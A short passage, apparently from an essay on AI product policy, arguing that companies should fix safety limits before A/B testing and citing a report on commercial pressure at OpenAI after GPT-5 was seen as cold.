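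A company should set its limits before it sees the A/B results, since the commercial pressure to waive them can be strong. Some users found GPT-5 cold after its launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.
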